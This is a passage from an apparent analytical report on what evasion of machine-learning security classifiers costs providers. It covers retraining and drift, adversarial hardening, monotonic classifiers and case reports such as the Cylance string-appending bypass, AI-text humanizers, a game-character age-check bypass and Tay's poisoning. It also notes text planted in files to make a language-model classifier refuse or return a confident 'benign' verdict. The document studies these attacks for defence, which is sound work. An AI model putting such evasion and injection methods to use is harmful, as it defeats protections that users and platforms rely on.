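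For *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have* (2023), Mink and colleagues interviewed 18 security practitioners about tools based on machine learning. They generally wanted to use such tools alongside older rule-based methods, and only a few considered resistance to attack a key factor when choosing a tool. Evasion may therefore have little effect on a purchase until it causes a failure that the buyer notices. Using several methods also makes a company less dependent on any one classifier, so it can lose confidence in one without cancelling the product.

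Researchers still run surveys of this kind. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) compares views from the two groups. But opinions about attacks are a poor substitute for records of what customers did. A stronger study would measure the same customers' confidence before and after a known evasion, then check whether they renewed.

### Customers after the CrowdStrike outage

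The closest thing to such a record comes from a failure that involved no attacker. On 19 July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to Falcon, its software for detecting attacks on computers. The update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks. The failure was hard for customers to miss, and many suffered large losses.

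Most of CrowdStrike's customers stayed. The company told investors that its gross retention rate was 97% at the end of October 2024, down less than half a percentage point. This rate is the share of annual subscription revenue from a year earlier that came from customers who have not since left. It does not count reduced spending by customers who stay. Net retention, which includes changes in their spending, was 115% in October and 112% at the end of January 2025. Existing customers as a group were still spending more than a year earlier, but the increase was shrinking.

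The October figure came too early to measure most customers' renewal decisions. If all contracts lasted one year and renewals were spread evenly, only about 28% would have come up for renewal between the outage and the end of October. A half-point fall in the overall rate would then mean a fall of about 1.8 points among customers whose contracts were up for renewal. Many security contracts run longer than a year, which would make the early figure even less informative.

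After the outage, CrowdStrike also offered customers packages with extra products and more flexible terms. These could have kept customers who would otherwise have left, but could also have reduced net retention by giving away products that customers might have bought. High retention may therefore partly reflect what CrowdStrike gave up to keep customers. Switching was also expensive, because a large company has to install and test new security software on thousands of computers.

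The CrowdStrike outage differs from evasion mainly in the kind of failure. Falcon crashed computers, but the update gave customers little reason to think that Falcon was worse at recognising malware, so they could regard the outage as a single testing mistake and wait for CrowdStrike to fix its procedures. Repeated evasions would raise doubts about whether the product does its main job, although most evasions are far less visible and disruptive than millions of crashed computers. The CrowdStrike figures make it doubtful that one well-publicised failure would drive most customers away, but they can't show how many would leave after a year of repeated evasions.

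## Measured costs of repair and retraining

A provider has to repair a failing classifier even if every customer stays. Researchers have measured parts of that work in labels, computing hours and lost detections, but rarely in money.

### The steps of a repair

Suppose malware starts to get past a scanner because its author has padded it with harmless code. A repair usually involves seven steps:

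1. Someone notices the failure, often a customer with an infected computer or an analyst who audits files that the scanner passed.
2. Analysts collect similar files and label each one malicious or benign.
3. They write a rule that blocks the versions they have found, which protects customers while the slower work goes on.
4. Engineers retrain the classifier on the new labels.
5. They run it on a large collection of benign files, look for new false positives and adjust the threshold.
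6. They release it, ideally to a small group of customers first.
7. They watch for further misses and for complaints about blocked files.

Noticing the failure can take longest, because no alert appears when a classifier misses a file. Labelling probably takes the most labour. According to *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026), either an expert takes the program apart or a sandbox runs it for a long time, and neither method is practical for large numbers of files. Each monthly update in the paper's experiments used 500 newly labelled files, and retraining took 0.24 hours (about 14 minutes) on one graphics card. At an assumed 15 minutes of analyst time per file, labelling those 500 files would take 125 hours.

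Automation can shorten the early steps. Microsoft's *Detonating a bad rabbit* (2017) describes a system that runs each new suspicious file in a sandbox and passes the recorded behaviour to its models. The company says this protected customers from the Bad Rabbit ransomware in 14 minutes. Even 14 minutes can be slow. Microsoft's *How artificial intelligence stopped an Emotet outbreak* (2018) describes a campaign that tried to infect over a thousand computers in the 30 minutes after its first attempt. Microsoft says its existing models blocked every attempt. If the models had failed and a repair had taken 14 minutes, the campaign would have reached about 470 computers before the repair was ready, assuming a steady rate. Both accounts come from the vendor and describe successes.

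To be 95% confident that a repaired classifier's false positive rate is below 0.1%, engineers need to test it on about 3,000 benign files without a single false alarm. Saul and colleagues describe a plausible repair that would have failed this test. A language model classified a harmless program as malicious partly because the program changed the computer's internet proxy settings. When they wrote a detection rule for that behavior and ran it on 7,006 benign files, it flagged 158 of them, or 2.3%. At that rate, a provider that scans a million benign files a day would have about 23,000 false alarms. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) notes that retraining on adversarial examples also drastically increased the false positive rate in earlier work.

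### How a classifier ages

Concept drift would force providers to retrain sometimes even if nobody tried to evade their classifiers. Many early experiments hid this problem. TESSERACT, a 2019 paper by Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, drew attention to two biases in malware research. Researchers had trained classifiers on files newer than some of the test files, which no real provider can do, and had tested them on unrealistic proportions of malware.

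In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) used 1.1 million programs submitted to VirusTotal between 2011 and 2014. They trained classifiers on scans from before a given date and tested them on the 40,000 scans that followed it. The table compares a classifier never updated after March 2013 with one retrained just before each test.

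| Test begins | TPR, never updated | FPR, never updated | TPR, retrained | FPR, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2013 | 68.1% | 0.9% | 68.1% | 0.9% |
| July 2013 | 71.1% | 1.7% | 85.0% | 0.8% |
| November 2013 | 67.5% | 5.7% | 73.7% | 0.9% |
| February 2014 | 58.0% | 9.6% | 69.3% | 1.1% |
| June 2014 | 46.6% | 3.8% | 76.9% | 0.9% |

The old classifier missed more malware and also flagged up to ten times as many benign programs as before. The increase in false positives suggests that evasion did not cause much of this drift, because an attacker who wants malware to pass has no reason to alter benign programs. Mislabelled malware among the "benign" files could account for some of the increase.

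Retraining on a fixed schedule may waste effort in months when little has changed. In *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026) compared three policies in 400 experiments: never retraining the classifier (80 experiments), retraining it on every new batch of files (80), and retraining it only when a separate program detected drift (240). They used 23,190 malicious Android apps from five families, sorted by date into batches of 50.

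Their best drift detector draws a boundary around most of the files in one batch and then counts how many files in the next batch fall outside it. It monitors the ratio

r = files outside / files inside

If 5 files in one batch fall outside and 45 inside, the ratio r is 0.11. If the next batch has 15 outside and 35 inside, r is 0.43. The change of 0.32 exceeds a threshold of 0.2, so it would trigger retraining. The detector needs no labels, so it can run before an analyst has looked at any of the files.

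The next table shows average results for a simple neural network. The results for the drift-triggered policies come from a middle setting among those with the best trade-offs between accuracy and retraining.

| When the classifier was retrained | Accuracy | Retraining avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 82.5% | All |
| Every batch | 96.7% | None |
| When the share of outliers changed | 94.9% | Over 65% |
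| When the files formed different clusters | 94.8% | Over 58% |
| When a statistical test found a difference between batches | 93.8% | Over 69% |

The outlier method avoided about two-thirds of the retraining, but the error rate rose from 3.3% to 5.1%, an increase of about half. The method makes sense only if the extra errors cost less than the retraining it avoids.

These figures probably overstate how well all the policies perform. The classifiers had to tell one malware family from another, and the tests included no benign apps. Berruz Chungata and colleagues also tuned the classifiers on the test files, which they say gives an upper bound on performance. They trained each new classifier on the first 30 files of a batch and tested it on the other 20, as if analysts had labelled the first 30 at once. The reported saving is in the number of models retrained and excludes labelling and staff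 time. A provider that labels files only after a drift alarm could save a similar share of labels, but the study did not measure this.

A drift trigger, like the score monitors described earlier, can easily miss a small evasion campaign. An attacker who wants to raise the provider's costs could also submit unusual files to set off needless retraining.

### Choosing which files to label

Active learning reduces the cost of labels by having experts label only a small selection of new files each month. The provider adds these files to the training data and retrains the classifier. Providers commonly select the files the classifier is least certain about. If three files score 0.02, 0.51 and 0.97 and the threshold is 0.5, the expert labels the one at 0.51, because its label is likely to improve the classifier most.

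Saul and colleagues retrained a conventional detector each month on labels for a random 1% of the previous month's Windows files, or about 66 files a month judging by the size of their dataset. Averaged over a year, the detector's true positive rate rose from 93.6% to 95.8% and its false positive rate fell from 0.10% to 0.08%. They cite earlier work on the same collection in which random selection did about as well as more complex methods.

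Other detectors need more labels. McFadden and colleagues used 400 a month in their Android study. Li and colleagues chose 500 because with fewer labels their detector became unusable at low false positive rates. At the assumed 15 minutes per file, monthly labelling in these studies would take about 17 to 125 hours.

Selecting uncertain files for expert review works better for drift than for successful evasion because, as with the phishing review queue, a well-disguised file never reaches an expert. Random selection can catch such files, but it finds rare attacks slowly. If 50 of the 6,600 new files in a month use the padding, a monthly random sample of 66 will include one every two months on average.

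### How much of the bill belongs to attackers

The cost of attacks is what the provider spends beyond what it would have spent without them. In an invented example, a provider retrains every month at $10,000 a time and makes two emergency repairs in a year after evasions, at $15,000 each. It spends $150,000 that year, and the attacks seem to account for $30,000 of it, or 20%.

That share depends on two assumptions. If each emergency repair replaces a scheduled retraining, the bill is $130,000. The attacks add $10,000 to the usual $120,000, or about 8% of the total. But attackers may also cause some of the routine retraining, since malware authors adapt their programs to current detectors. If half of the $120,000 for routine retraining is spent keeping up with evasion, attacks account for $90,000 of the original $150,000, or 60%.

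The total cost of each retraining doesn't show how much of it was due to evasion. A provider could narrow the range by checking how many files in a random sample of missed files contain material that serves only to evade detection. It could then retrain a classifier without those files and test it on the remaining malware, to see how much of the routine work would have been needed anyway. Saul and colleagues list upkeep among the main problems of malware detectors and say the expense can be significant, but they give no amount and do not divide it between attacks and other changes.

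### The price of hardening

The cost of hardening a classifier in advance is easier to isolate, because researchers can train the same classifier with and without the hardening. Li and colleagues trained a Windows malware detector that already adapts to drift both ways. The detector turns each file into an image and learns to match features of older malware, from March to May 2024, with those of newer files. They updated it for each of five successive months and tested each version on the following month's malware.

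They used two attacks. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a white-box attack that repeats the fast gradient sign step described earlier and keeps the total change within a fixed limit. It alters only the image, so the result may not correspond to a working program. MalGuise is a black-box, problem-space attack that reroutes some of a program's function calls through added code, without changing what the program does. It uses the detector's scores to choose its changes.

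The defences trained the detector on files altered by one of these attacks. The table gives averages over the five months. Attack success and TPR are also averaged over FPR settings of 0.5%, 1% and 2%. The PGD column shows the stronger version of the attack, which can change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range.

| Training | PGD success | MalGuise success | TPR without an attack | Hours per monthly update |
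|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hardening | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 0.24 |
| MalGuise on new malware | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 0.76 |
| MalGuise on old and new malware | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 18.40 |
| PGD on old and new files, weaker version | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% | 0.90 |
| PGD on old and new files, stronger version | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% | 0.90 |

The most expensive defence took 18.40 hours per update, compared with 0.76 for the cheaper one, and reduced MalGuise's success by only another 1.9 percentage points. It also lowered TPR by between 32 and 44 points, depending on the FPR setting. (The paper gives this as a percentage, but the averages show that it means percentage points.)

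That loss outweighs any gain in robustness. If attackers used MalGuise on 1,000 malicious files, the ordinary detector would catch about 612, the cheaper defence 664 and the expensive one only 303. These figures are approximate because Li and colleagues measured attack success only on malware that all nine versions of the detector caught. Those files are probably easier to detect than most, but the gap is too large for this to change the ranking.

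The less demanding defence is worthwhile on these figures. It needs no extra labels and adds about half an hour of computing to an update that might already require 125 hours of analysts' time. It catches more malware than the unhardened detector once about 5% of malicious files use the attack. The stronger PGD defence is harder to justify. It lowers TPR by 12.8 points, so it is worthwhile only if at least 20% of malicious files use a PGD-style disguise, and attackers would first need to build working programs that match the altered images.

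Running one graphics card for 18 hours costs little, but the time grows with the amount of data. Nearly all of those hours went to attacking roughly 3,000 older malware samples, with 30 parallel processes together completing one about every 21 seconds. At that rate, a million samples would take the same machine about 240 days. A large provider would need many more machines, or would have to harden the classifier on a selection of its data.

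### Why robustness costs accuracy

A malware classifier uses whatever features best separate malware from benign files, and some of these are easy for an attacker to change. Adversarial training makes it rely less on the easily changed features. The others may separate ordinary files less well, so the provider loses some detections or accepts more false positives. Similarly, the toy spam filter began to block the pharmacy receipt after its owner stopped counting innocuous words.

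Only part of the large accuracy loss in the MalGuise defence comes from this trade-off. Li and colleagues replaced the older malware in the training data with disguised versions of it, so the detector learned partly from files that resembled neither the original older malware nor the newer malware in the test. Training on both the original and disguised versions might have reduced accuracy less, but they did not try this.

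Hardening also has to match the attack. Training against MalGuise gave no protection from PGD, and training against PGD did not reliably help against MalGuise. The weaker PGD training also left the detector open to stronger PGD attacks. A provider worried about several attacks therefore needs several defences. Li and colleagues suggest running separately hardened detectors together and blocking a file if any of them flags it. They did not test this, and each extra detector could add false positives.

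A detector's original design can matter more than any of this training. MalGuise evaded the unhardened detector only 12.9% of the time, but it evaded MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes, more than 90% of the time. Li and colleagues had not designed the detector to resist this attack, but they think that converting the file to an image and compressing its features blurs the small, local changes that MalGuise makes.

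### Classifiers that padding cannot fool

A monotonic classifier is one whose malware score cannot fall when someone adds content to a file. Formally, if every feature of x′ is at least as large as the same feature of x, then

f(x) ≤ f(x′)

The provider of the spam filter without negative weights, mentioned earlier, would not have to retrain it each time a spammer chose different padding.

For malware, choosing the features is the difficult part. Incer and colleagues kept those that an attacker can easily change in only one direction. For example, a malware author can easily import an extra software library, but removing one that the program uses may break the program. They dropped features that an attacker can change at will, such as internet addresses, and rewrote others to fit the rule. One rewritten feature is 1 if a program lacks a particular trusted company's digital signature and 0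 if the signature is present, so removing the signature can only make the program look worse. About 100,000 of the original 200,000 features remained.

Restricting the classifier to be monotonic reduced the average true positive rate from 74.6% to 61.9%, at a false positive rate of about 1%. Running an ordinary classifier alongside the monotonic one, and blocking a file if either flagged it, recovered most of this loss. In one combination, the pair caught 73% of malware, about the same as an ordinary classifier. The monotonic classifier alone caught 56%, and padding can't reduce the pair's detection rate below that. If both arrangements cause similar numbers of false positives, the pair is worth using over the ordinary classifier alone even when padding would otherwise hide only 1% or 2% of malware.

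Microsoft added monotonic classifiers to its own antivirus product in late 2018. In a post that appears to date from 2019, it reports using three of them, again alongside ordinary classifiers because the monotonic ones detect less malware overall. On an average of 200,000 devices a month, one of the three blocked malware that no other model caught. Microsoft doesn't give the false positive rate or the cost of running these models, so it is unclear whether the extra detections were worth the money.

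Monotonic classifiers leave several attacks open:

- An attacker can remove or replace suspicious content instead of adding harmless content, for example by reaching the same result with different library functions.
- Malware that recognises a sandbox can stay inactive there. Many of the features used by Incer and colleagues describe a program's behaviour in a sandbox, so the score can fall even though the file's dangerous code is still in place. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies the rule to logs of running programs, where added activity cannot lower the score, but it does not make a program reveal what it avoids doing.
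- An attacker may obtain a trusted signature. Incer and colleagues presumed this was infeasible, but Microsoft lists several malware families whose authors tricked certificate authorities or abused certificates in other ways. Microsoft's models ignore signatures that count in a file's favour.
- Someone who wants false alarms can add suspicious content to harmless files, and nothing else in those files can offset it. The design may therefore make chaff easier to produce.

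Monotonic classifiers do not avoid drift either. The version that Incer and colleagues trained in March 2013 caught 57% of malware at first but only 44% in June 2014. Over the same period, its false positive rate rose from 1.0% to as high as 9.1%. The monotonic design eliminates repairs caused by padding, but the classifier still needs routine retraining.

### Several detectors, and answers that never come

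A provider can also combine detectors that examine different things, so that an attacker has to disguise a file in several ways. Microsoft describes its monotonic models as one component among many. Trident, the system built by Saul and colleagues, combines three methods and takes a majority vote:

- a conventional classifier that examines the file without running it;
- rules that look for suspicious behaviour in a sandbox report;
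- a language model that reads the same report.

The language model also wrote the rules. It produced 13,998 from the first month's malware, and Saul and colleagues kept 8,648 that worked properly and flagged none of that month's benign files. The system consults the language model about a file only if the classifier and the rules disagree.

Trident caught 96.4% of malware over the following year with a false positive rate of 0.03%, slightly better than the conventional detector retrained monthly, and it needed no new labels. Malicious behaviour seems to change more slowly than the contents of files. Saul and colleagues describe a sample from a family that first appeared four months after training. The conventional classifier missed it, but several rules matched behaviour it shared with older families.

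The language model's training data may have included these files, since the collection was several years old. Saul and colleagues therefore wrote new rules from 2026 malware and tested them on 589 other samples from that year. The rules caught 93.9% of them, which makes memorisation an unlikely explanation for the results, but the test covered too short a period to show how well the rules would keep working on later malware.

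Trident avoids the work of labeling files but has to run them in a sandbox, which can take five minutes or more per sample. At five minutes each, 10,000 files a day would occupy about 35 sandboxes around the clock, so Saul and colleagues expect a real product to handle easy files by other means. The main weakness is again malware that stays inactive in a sandbox. Saul and colleagues found that most of the malware missed by the rules had left almost empty reports. The conventional classifier is supposed to catch these files, but an attacker could also pad them to get past it. Saul and colleagues did not test an attack on the rules and the classifier at once.

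A language model may also refuse to answer, and the provider then has to decide whether to let the file through, keep it blocked or send it to a person or another detector. In a trial with 500 malicious and 500 benign sandbox reports, Google's Gemini 3 Pro returned no verdict on three malicious reports because of its rules on prohibited content. Counting these refusals as detections raised its true positive rate from 96.2% to 96.8%. It added no false positives in this trial because the model refused none of the benign reports.

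Sending files that trigger refusals to an analyst is safer than blocking them all, but the added work depends on how often harmless files trigger refusals. Finding no refusals in 500 benign reports is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.6%. At that rate, a provider that checks 10,000 benign files a day would have about 60 extra reviews a day, though the fewest possible is none.

Escalation would have dealt with the nuclear-weapon request in the script that ESET found. It doesn't help when text causes the model to give a confident "benign" verdict, because there is no refusal to escalate. It also gives an attacker an easy way to fill the review queue. If an attacker put the same request in 1,000 harmless files and the model refused each time, analysts who need 15 minutes per file would have 250 hours of work. Grouping files that contain the same text, or removing comments before classification,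 would limit this.

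## Case reports: from the first bypass to the repair

A case report can follow one deployed classifier from the first error to the repair, which none of the experiments do. It can't show what would have happened without the attack, so each causal link in the report needs a check for other explanations.

### Cylance, 2019

In July 2019 the Australian security firm Skylight Cyber announced that it could get almost any malware past Cylance, an antivirus product owned by BlackBerry. Its researchers had taken text strings from a video game that the product treated as safe and added them to malicious files without changing the malicious code.

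*Case Studies Page*, an early version of MITRE's case records, explains that this worked because Cylance had a second model whose favourable verdict overrode the main model's. SC Media traces the bias to Cylance's programmers, who had put some of the game's files on a trusted list, perhaps to stop false positives. If so, an earlier repair gave attackers a way to cause false negatives.

Most of the dates come from SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass* and CERT/CC's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019). CERT/CC is an American centre that coordinates reports of software flaws.

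| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 July 2019 | Skylight publishes its findings without warning Cylance first |
| 21 July | Cylance acknowledges the weakness and issues a patch, beginning with its cloud systems |
| Following days | Cylance sends new software to customers' computers |
| 1 August | CERT/CC publishes its own assessment |

The reported success rates differ. Skylight's post, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, claims success with all ten of the top malware programs of May 2019 and close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. SecurityWeek gives "over 83%" for the same sample and CERT/CC about 85%. Cylance measured 50% in its own tests. Chance doesn't explain the gap between Cylance's figure and the others, because with 384 files it could move the result by only about four percentage points either way. Cylance may have used different files or a stricter definition of success. The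 company told SecurityWeek that the trick bypassed only one of the product's anti-malware components, and only in certain circumstances.

The disagreement over the rate hardly matters to an attacker. CERT/CC judged that an attack would take little effort at either rate. If each file has an independent 50% chance of passing, an attacker with five different malicious programs has a 97% chance of getting at least one through.

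So the first link is well documented, on a product that companies were using. The second is weaker. Skylight made sure that everybody noticed, but MITRE classes the case as an exercise, and there is no documented attack in which criminals used the strings. Skylight withheld the name of the game to give Cylance time for a repair. Somebody else may have found the weakness earlier, so the three days between publication and patch are only the shortest possible period of exposure. (MITRE dates the case to 7 September 2019, although Skylight published its findings in July. Anyone who measured the repair time from that date would find that Cylance had fixed the problem seven weeks before the attack.)

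Neither CERT/CC nor SecurityWeek reports that a customer left. Skylight said it had chosen Cylance for practical reasons and believed that other AI-based products had similar weaknesses. A customer who believed this had little reason to switch to one of those products. Skylight also drew some of the criticism. Loeb (2019), in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, asked how much the firm had damaged its credibility by publishing without warning Cylance.

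BlackBerry had bought Cylance for about $1.4 billion earlier in 2019, and in December 2024 it agreed to sell the business for $160 million and some shares. The sale came more than five years after the bypass, and competition or BlackBerry's own management could explain the lower price, so the loss of value shouldn't be attributed to the bypass. Evidence for a connection would have to come from customers who said they left because of the bypass, or from a rise in cancellations soon after July 2019.

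The repair is the best-documented part of the case. Cylance described three changes to CERT/CC:

- It added controls that detect tampering with a file's features and keep it from affecting the score.
- It changed the model so that it detects when certain features carry too much weight.
- It removed the features that were easiest to manipulate.

Cylance did this work within days of the disclosure and in response to it, so the attack caused some spending, though the amount is unknown. The company called its models "living models" that need "periodic retraining and field servicing", so some of the work might have happened later anyway. The removed features presumably helped to recognise some ordinary files too, but Cylance published no comparison of the product's accuracy before and after.

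Cylance called the weakness "fully remediated". CERT/CC expected the patch to stop the particular strings from working and make similar tricks harder to find, but thought attackers could "almost certainly" still use the remaining features to evade the classifier. It advised customers to add another layer of detection, for instance on their mail servers. Customers who did so would bear part of the cost of the weakness, even if they still fully trusted Cylance.

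### AI-text detectors, 2023 to 2026

Detectors of AI-written text have lost much more visible support than Cylance did, but mostly for a different reason. OpenAI released a free detector on 31 January 2023. Its announcement, *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023), reported that the classifier caught 26% of AI-written texts in a difficult test set and wrongly flagged 9% of texts by people. Suppose a teacher checks 1,000 essays, of which 200 are AI-written. At those rates, the classifier flags 52 of the AI-written essays and 72 of the other 800, so most of the students it flags wrote their own essays.

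On 20 July 2023 OpenAI withdrew its classifier for AI-written text because of its "low rate of accuracy". It had warned at the launch that people could edit such text to escape detection, and that it was unclear whether detectors would keep an advantage in the long term. The classifier's accuracy was already poor before anyone outside the company could attack it, which is enough to explain the withdrawal, though evasion may have made it even less useful.

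Companies have since begun selling tools, often called humanizers, that reword AI-written text so that these detectors classify it as human-written. In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text*, Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) cut one detector's true positive rate from 70.3% to 4.6%, at a false positive rate of 1%, by rewording the text.

Turnitin, whose software many universities use to check for plagiarism, added an AI-text detector in April 2023 and a feature that looks for text altered by humanizers in August 2025. The second addition is unusually clear evidence that evasion led to a repair. A feature aimed at humanizers has no purpose unless people use them, whereas concept drift alone could have forced Turnitin to retrain its detector for new language models. The cost is not public, and Turnitin also had a commercial reason to advertise a new feature.

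Universities were already switching off Turnitin's detector. Vanderbilt University did so in August 2023. It had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin in the previous year and calculated that Turnitin's stated false positive rate of 1% would have meant about 750 wrongly flagged papers. It also objected that Turnitin did not explain how the detector classified papers. The Australian Catholic University stopped using the detector in March 2025. The Australian broadcaster ABC later reported that the university had recorded almost 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% related to AI, and had dismissed around a quarter of all referrals. The University of Cape Town dropped AI detectors in October 2025, and Curtin University in Australia disabled Turnitin's from 1 January 2026.

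Customers abandoned this AI-writing detector, which is rare in the evidence on trust. The main public complaint was that it accused honest students. As with the spam filter, evasion lets more AI-written papers through but doesn't directly cause false accusations.

Cape Town mentioned false negatives as well as false positives, so concern about missed AI text may have contributed to its decision. That concern need not have been about evasion, because detectors also miss AI text that nobody has reworded.

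Evasion could contribute to false accusations indirectly. A provider that makes its detector more sensitive to catch reworded text may flag more honest writing, just as the repaired spam filter blocked the pharmacy receipt. An honest student who fears an accusation also has a reason to run his own essay through a humanizer, and Turnitin's new feature might then flag it. Either effect would link evasion to the distrust that universities report. Turnitin could measure the first effect by comparing false positive rates with and without the new feature on the same set of student essays, all written before AI tools existed.

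### Facial age checks, 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 the UK began to enforce the parts of its Online Safety Act that require platforms to keep children away from pornography and other harmful content. The chat service Discord had users prove their age through a company called k-ID, with an identity document or a short video of their face. The software estimates a person's age without trying to identify them. It also asks the user to open and close their mouth, a liveness check meant to confirm that a real person is in front of the camera.

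On 25 July a user posted that he had passed the age check with the face of a character from *Death Stranding*, a video game that lets players change the character's expression. PC Gamer tried this and also passed. HotHardware's *Forget VPNs, Death Stranding's Photo Mode Defeats Age Verification* reported that it worked on Reddit too.

The user may have been an adult. According to PinkNews' *Users claim Discord’s age verification test can be tricked* (2025), he said that his computer had no webcam and the app on his phone was out of date. GamesRadar+'s *UK's controversial online safety law requires Discord users to scan their face* presents the trick as a way to protect privacy. If an adult uses it, the software correctly classifies them as an adult, but does so by scanning the character's face instead of theirs. The age estimate was reasonable, because the character is modelled on a middle-aged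 actor, but the liveness check failed because it accepted a picture on a screen as a person.

A more accurate age estimate would not have helped. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining facial age estimation*, reports a mean error of 3.08 years in tests by NIST. Some services allow for such errors with a margin called Challenge 25, which sends anyone who appears younger than 25 to a further check. The table shows roughly how this works if errors are normally distributed around the true age, with a standard deviation of about 3.9 years.

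| Face shown to the camera | Passes if the limit is 18 | Passes if the limit is 25 |
|---|---|---|
| A 16-year-old's own face | 30% | 1% |
| A 20-year-old's own face | 70% | 10% |
| A 30-year-old's own face | Almost 100% | 90% |
| A 50-year-old's face, whoever shows it | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

The higher limit stops nearly all 16-year-olds who show their own faces, but it doesn't help against those who show someone else's. It also sends most 20-year-olds and one in ten 30-year-olds to another check.

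A survey by the Youth Endowment Fund, a British charity, suggests that teenagers often avoid the classifier altogether. It found that 32% of teenagers in England and Wales had got round an online age check, according to Biometric Update's *New data on age check circumvention helps build case for platform accountability*. Gândul's *Unul din trei adolescenți din Marea Britanie a ocolit verificările de vârstă*, a Romanian news report on the survey, gives the sample as 9,988 children surveyed between May and July 2026 and describes more of the methods used.

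| Method | Share of teenagers | What the face check examines |
|---|---|---|
| A virtual private network (VPN), which makes the user appear to be in another country | 12% | Nothing |
| A site without age checks | 9% | Nothing |
| An adult's account or device, without permission | Over 8% | Usually nothing |
| An adult who helps with the face check | Over 6% | Presumably the adult's face |
| An adult's identity document, borrowed | 5% | Usually the document instead |
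| An adult's identity document, taken without permission | 3.9% | Usually the document instead |

The shares add up to more than 32%, so some teenagers must have used several methods. About 600 of those surveyed had asked an adult to help with a face check. If the adult showed his own face and the software classified him as an adult, the classification was correct. The survey therefore shows that evading the rule is common, but it doesn't measure the classifier's error rate.

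Discord and k-ID can't easily work out that rate from their own records either. PC Gamer points out that the service keeps no image to compare later, so it can't discover afterwards that a user showed it a game character. Discord says that the video never leaves the user's device. This protects users if someone breaks into the company's systems, but it also prevents analysts from collecting and labeling examples of the failure, which are the first steps of an ordinary repair. The companies learned of this bypass because a user boasted about it, and they may never learn of users who keep quiet.

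Many people distrust age checks, but the published objections mostly concern things other than bypasses. *Discord Voluntarily Pushes Mandatory Age Verification Despite Recent Data Breach* (2026), from the American digital-rights group EFF, argues that identity data tends to leak and that users have to take the platforms' promises on trust. Other objections concern mistakes about people who were not cheating. TechRadar's *Gamers are getting around Discord's new UK age verification tools* says that Discord's check classified its reporter as a young teenager. In FIRE's *The internet is becoming one giant age gate*, a 24-year-old writes that the check on the gaming platform Roblox estimated their age at 19. FIRE campaigns for free speech, so it is not neutral, but a five-year error is not surprising when the mean error is about three years.

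The Youth Endowment Fund's findings are a closer example of distrust caused by evasion. The charity said they "raise fresh questions" about how well online protections work. Biometric Update, a trade publication, replied that the survey did not count the teenagers whom age checks had kept away from harmful content. Without that number, we can't tell from the 32% whether the checks are worth having.

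Platforms are still buying the software. Mondaq's *Facial Age Estimation* calls it the emerging market standard in the UK. On 15 June 2026 the government proposed a social media ban for under-16s from early 2027, which will probably increase demand. These purchases are poor evidence of trust, because the law requires many platforms to check ages somehow. A platform that doubts its face check may still prefer it to asking every user for a passport.

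The law also gives platforms a reason to repair a check that no customer has complained about. Gizmodo's *Death Stranding Is Helping UK Users Bypass Age Verification Laws* puts the maximum fine at £18 million or 10% of a company's global revenue, whichever is higher. Ofcom, the regulator, does not prescribe a technology, but according to Mondaq it requires age checks to meet standards that include technical accuracy. The first press reports appeared within days of the bypass, too early to show what Discord or k-ID did about it, so any claim about the cost of the repair would be a guess. MITRE recommends deepfake detection for face checks, such as checking for unnatural facial movements, but its catalogue gives no figures on how well this would work against a game character.

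### The fraud against Shanghai's tax office

The face-check fraud in ATLAS caused far larger losses. Two people bought face photographs and personal details on an online black market and used them to register accounts with Shanghai's tax system. To pass the live-face check, they supplied a video made from a photograph, with effects such as blinking. They then sent invoices from a shell company to supposed clients. MITRE says the scheme began in 2018 and brought in $77 million.

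The software seems to have failed in the same way as Discord's age check. It probably recognised the victim's face correctly, because the video showed the victim, but it wrongly treated the video as proof that the victim was present. A better face-matching model might not have prevented the fraud, but a phone that the fraudsters could not tamper with might have.

The record of this prominent case has gaps. *Case Studies Page* describes the same method, including the use of a victim's identity, but mentions no tax office or money and gives no published source. MITRE now cites a *Wall Street Journal* article and credits the report to a security team at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. The original entry may have described a general technique, and MITRE may have added the Shanghai fraud later as an example. Because the fraudsters worked with invoices, the $77 million could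 be the face value of the invoices rather than the amount they kept. MITRE does not say who bore the loss.

MITRE dates the incident to 2020, so the scheme may have gone on for about two years. If so, the errors recurred, and for a long time nobody noticed or stopped them. There is no record of how the authorities discovered the fraud, what they repaired or what the repair cost. MITRE's entry covers evasion and financial harm, but not integrity erosion or reputational damage. Taxpayers may well have lost confidence in the face check, but they couldn't switch to another tax office.

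MITRE describes a better-documented American case. Between October 2020 and December 2021, a man filed at least 180 false claims for unemployment benefits in California and received at least $3.4 million. He put photographs of himself in a wig on forged driving licences, then wore the same wig in the selfies he sent to ID.me, a company that verifies identities. His face matched the photographs on the licences, so the error was accepting the licences.

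In this case, ID.me and the state's employment department identified the fraud and reported it. In May 2023 a court sentenced the man to six years and nine months in prison for this and another fraud. MITRE blames flaws in ID.me's process "at the time", which suggests that the company has since fixed them, but it gives no details or costs. It again lists evasion and financial harm but doesn't mention lost trust. In both cases, the only figures given are for direct losses from fraud.

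### Tay, a boundary case

Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to post racist messages, comes closer than the other cases to what MITRE means by integrity erosion. Microsoft launched Tay in March 2016, took it offline within 24 hours, and then publicly apologised. The damage was immediately visible, and the attack clearly caused the shutdown.

But Tay was not a classifier, and MITRE lists the case under poisoning, followed by *Erode AI Model Integrity*, not under evasion. MITRE applies the second label because Tay began to repeat hateful language to innocent users. That describes how the model got worse, but not how far trust fell or what Microsoft spent. Microsoft also retired Tay instead of repairing it, so there is no retraining cost to measure.

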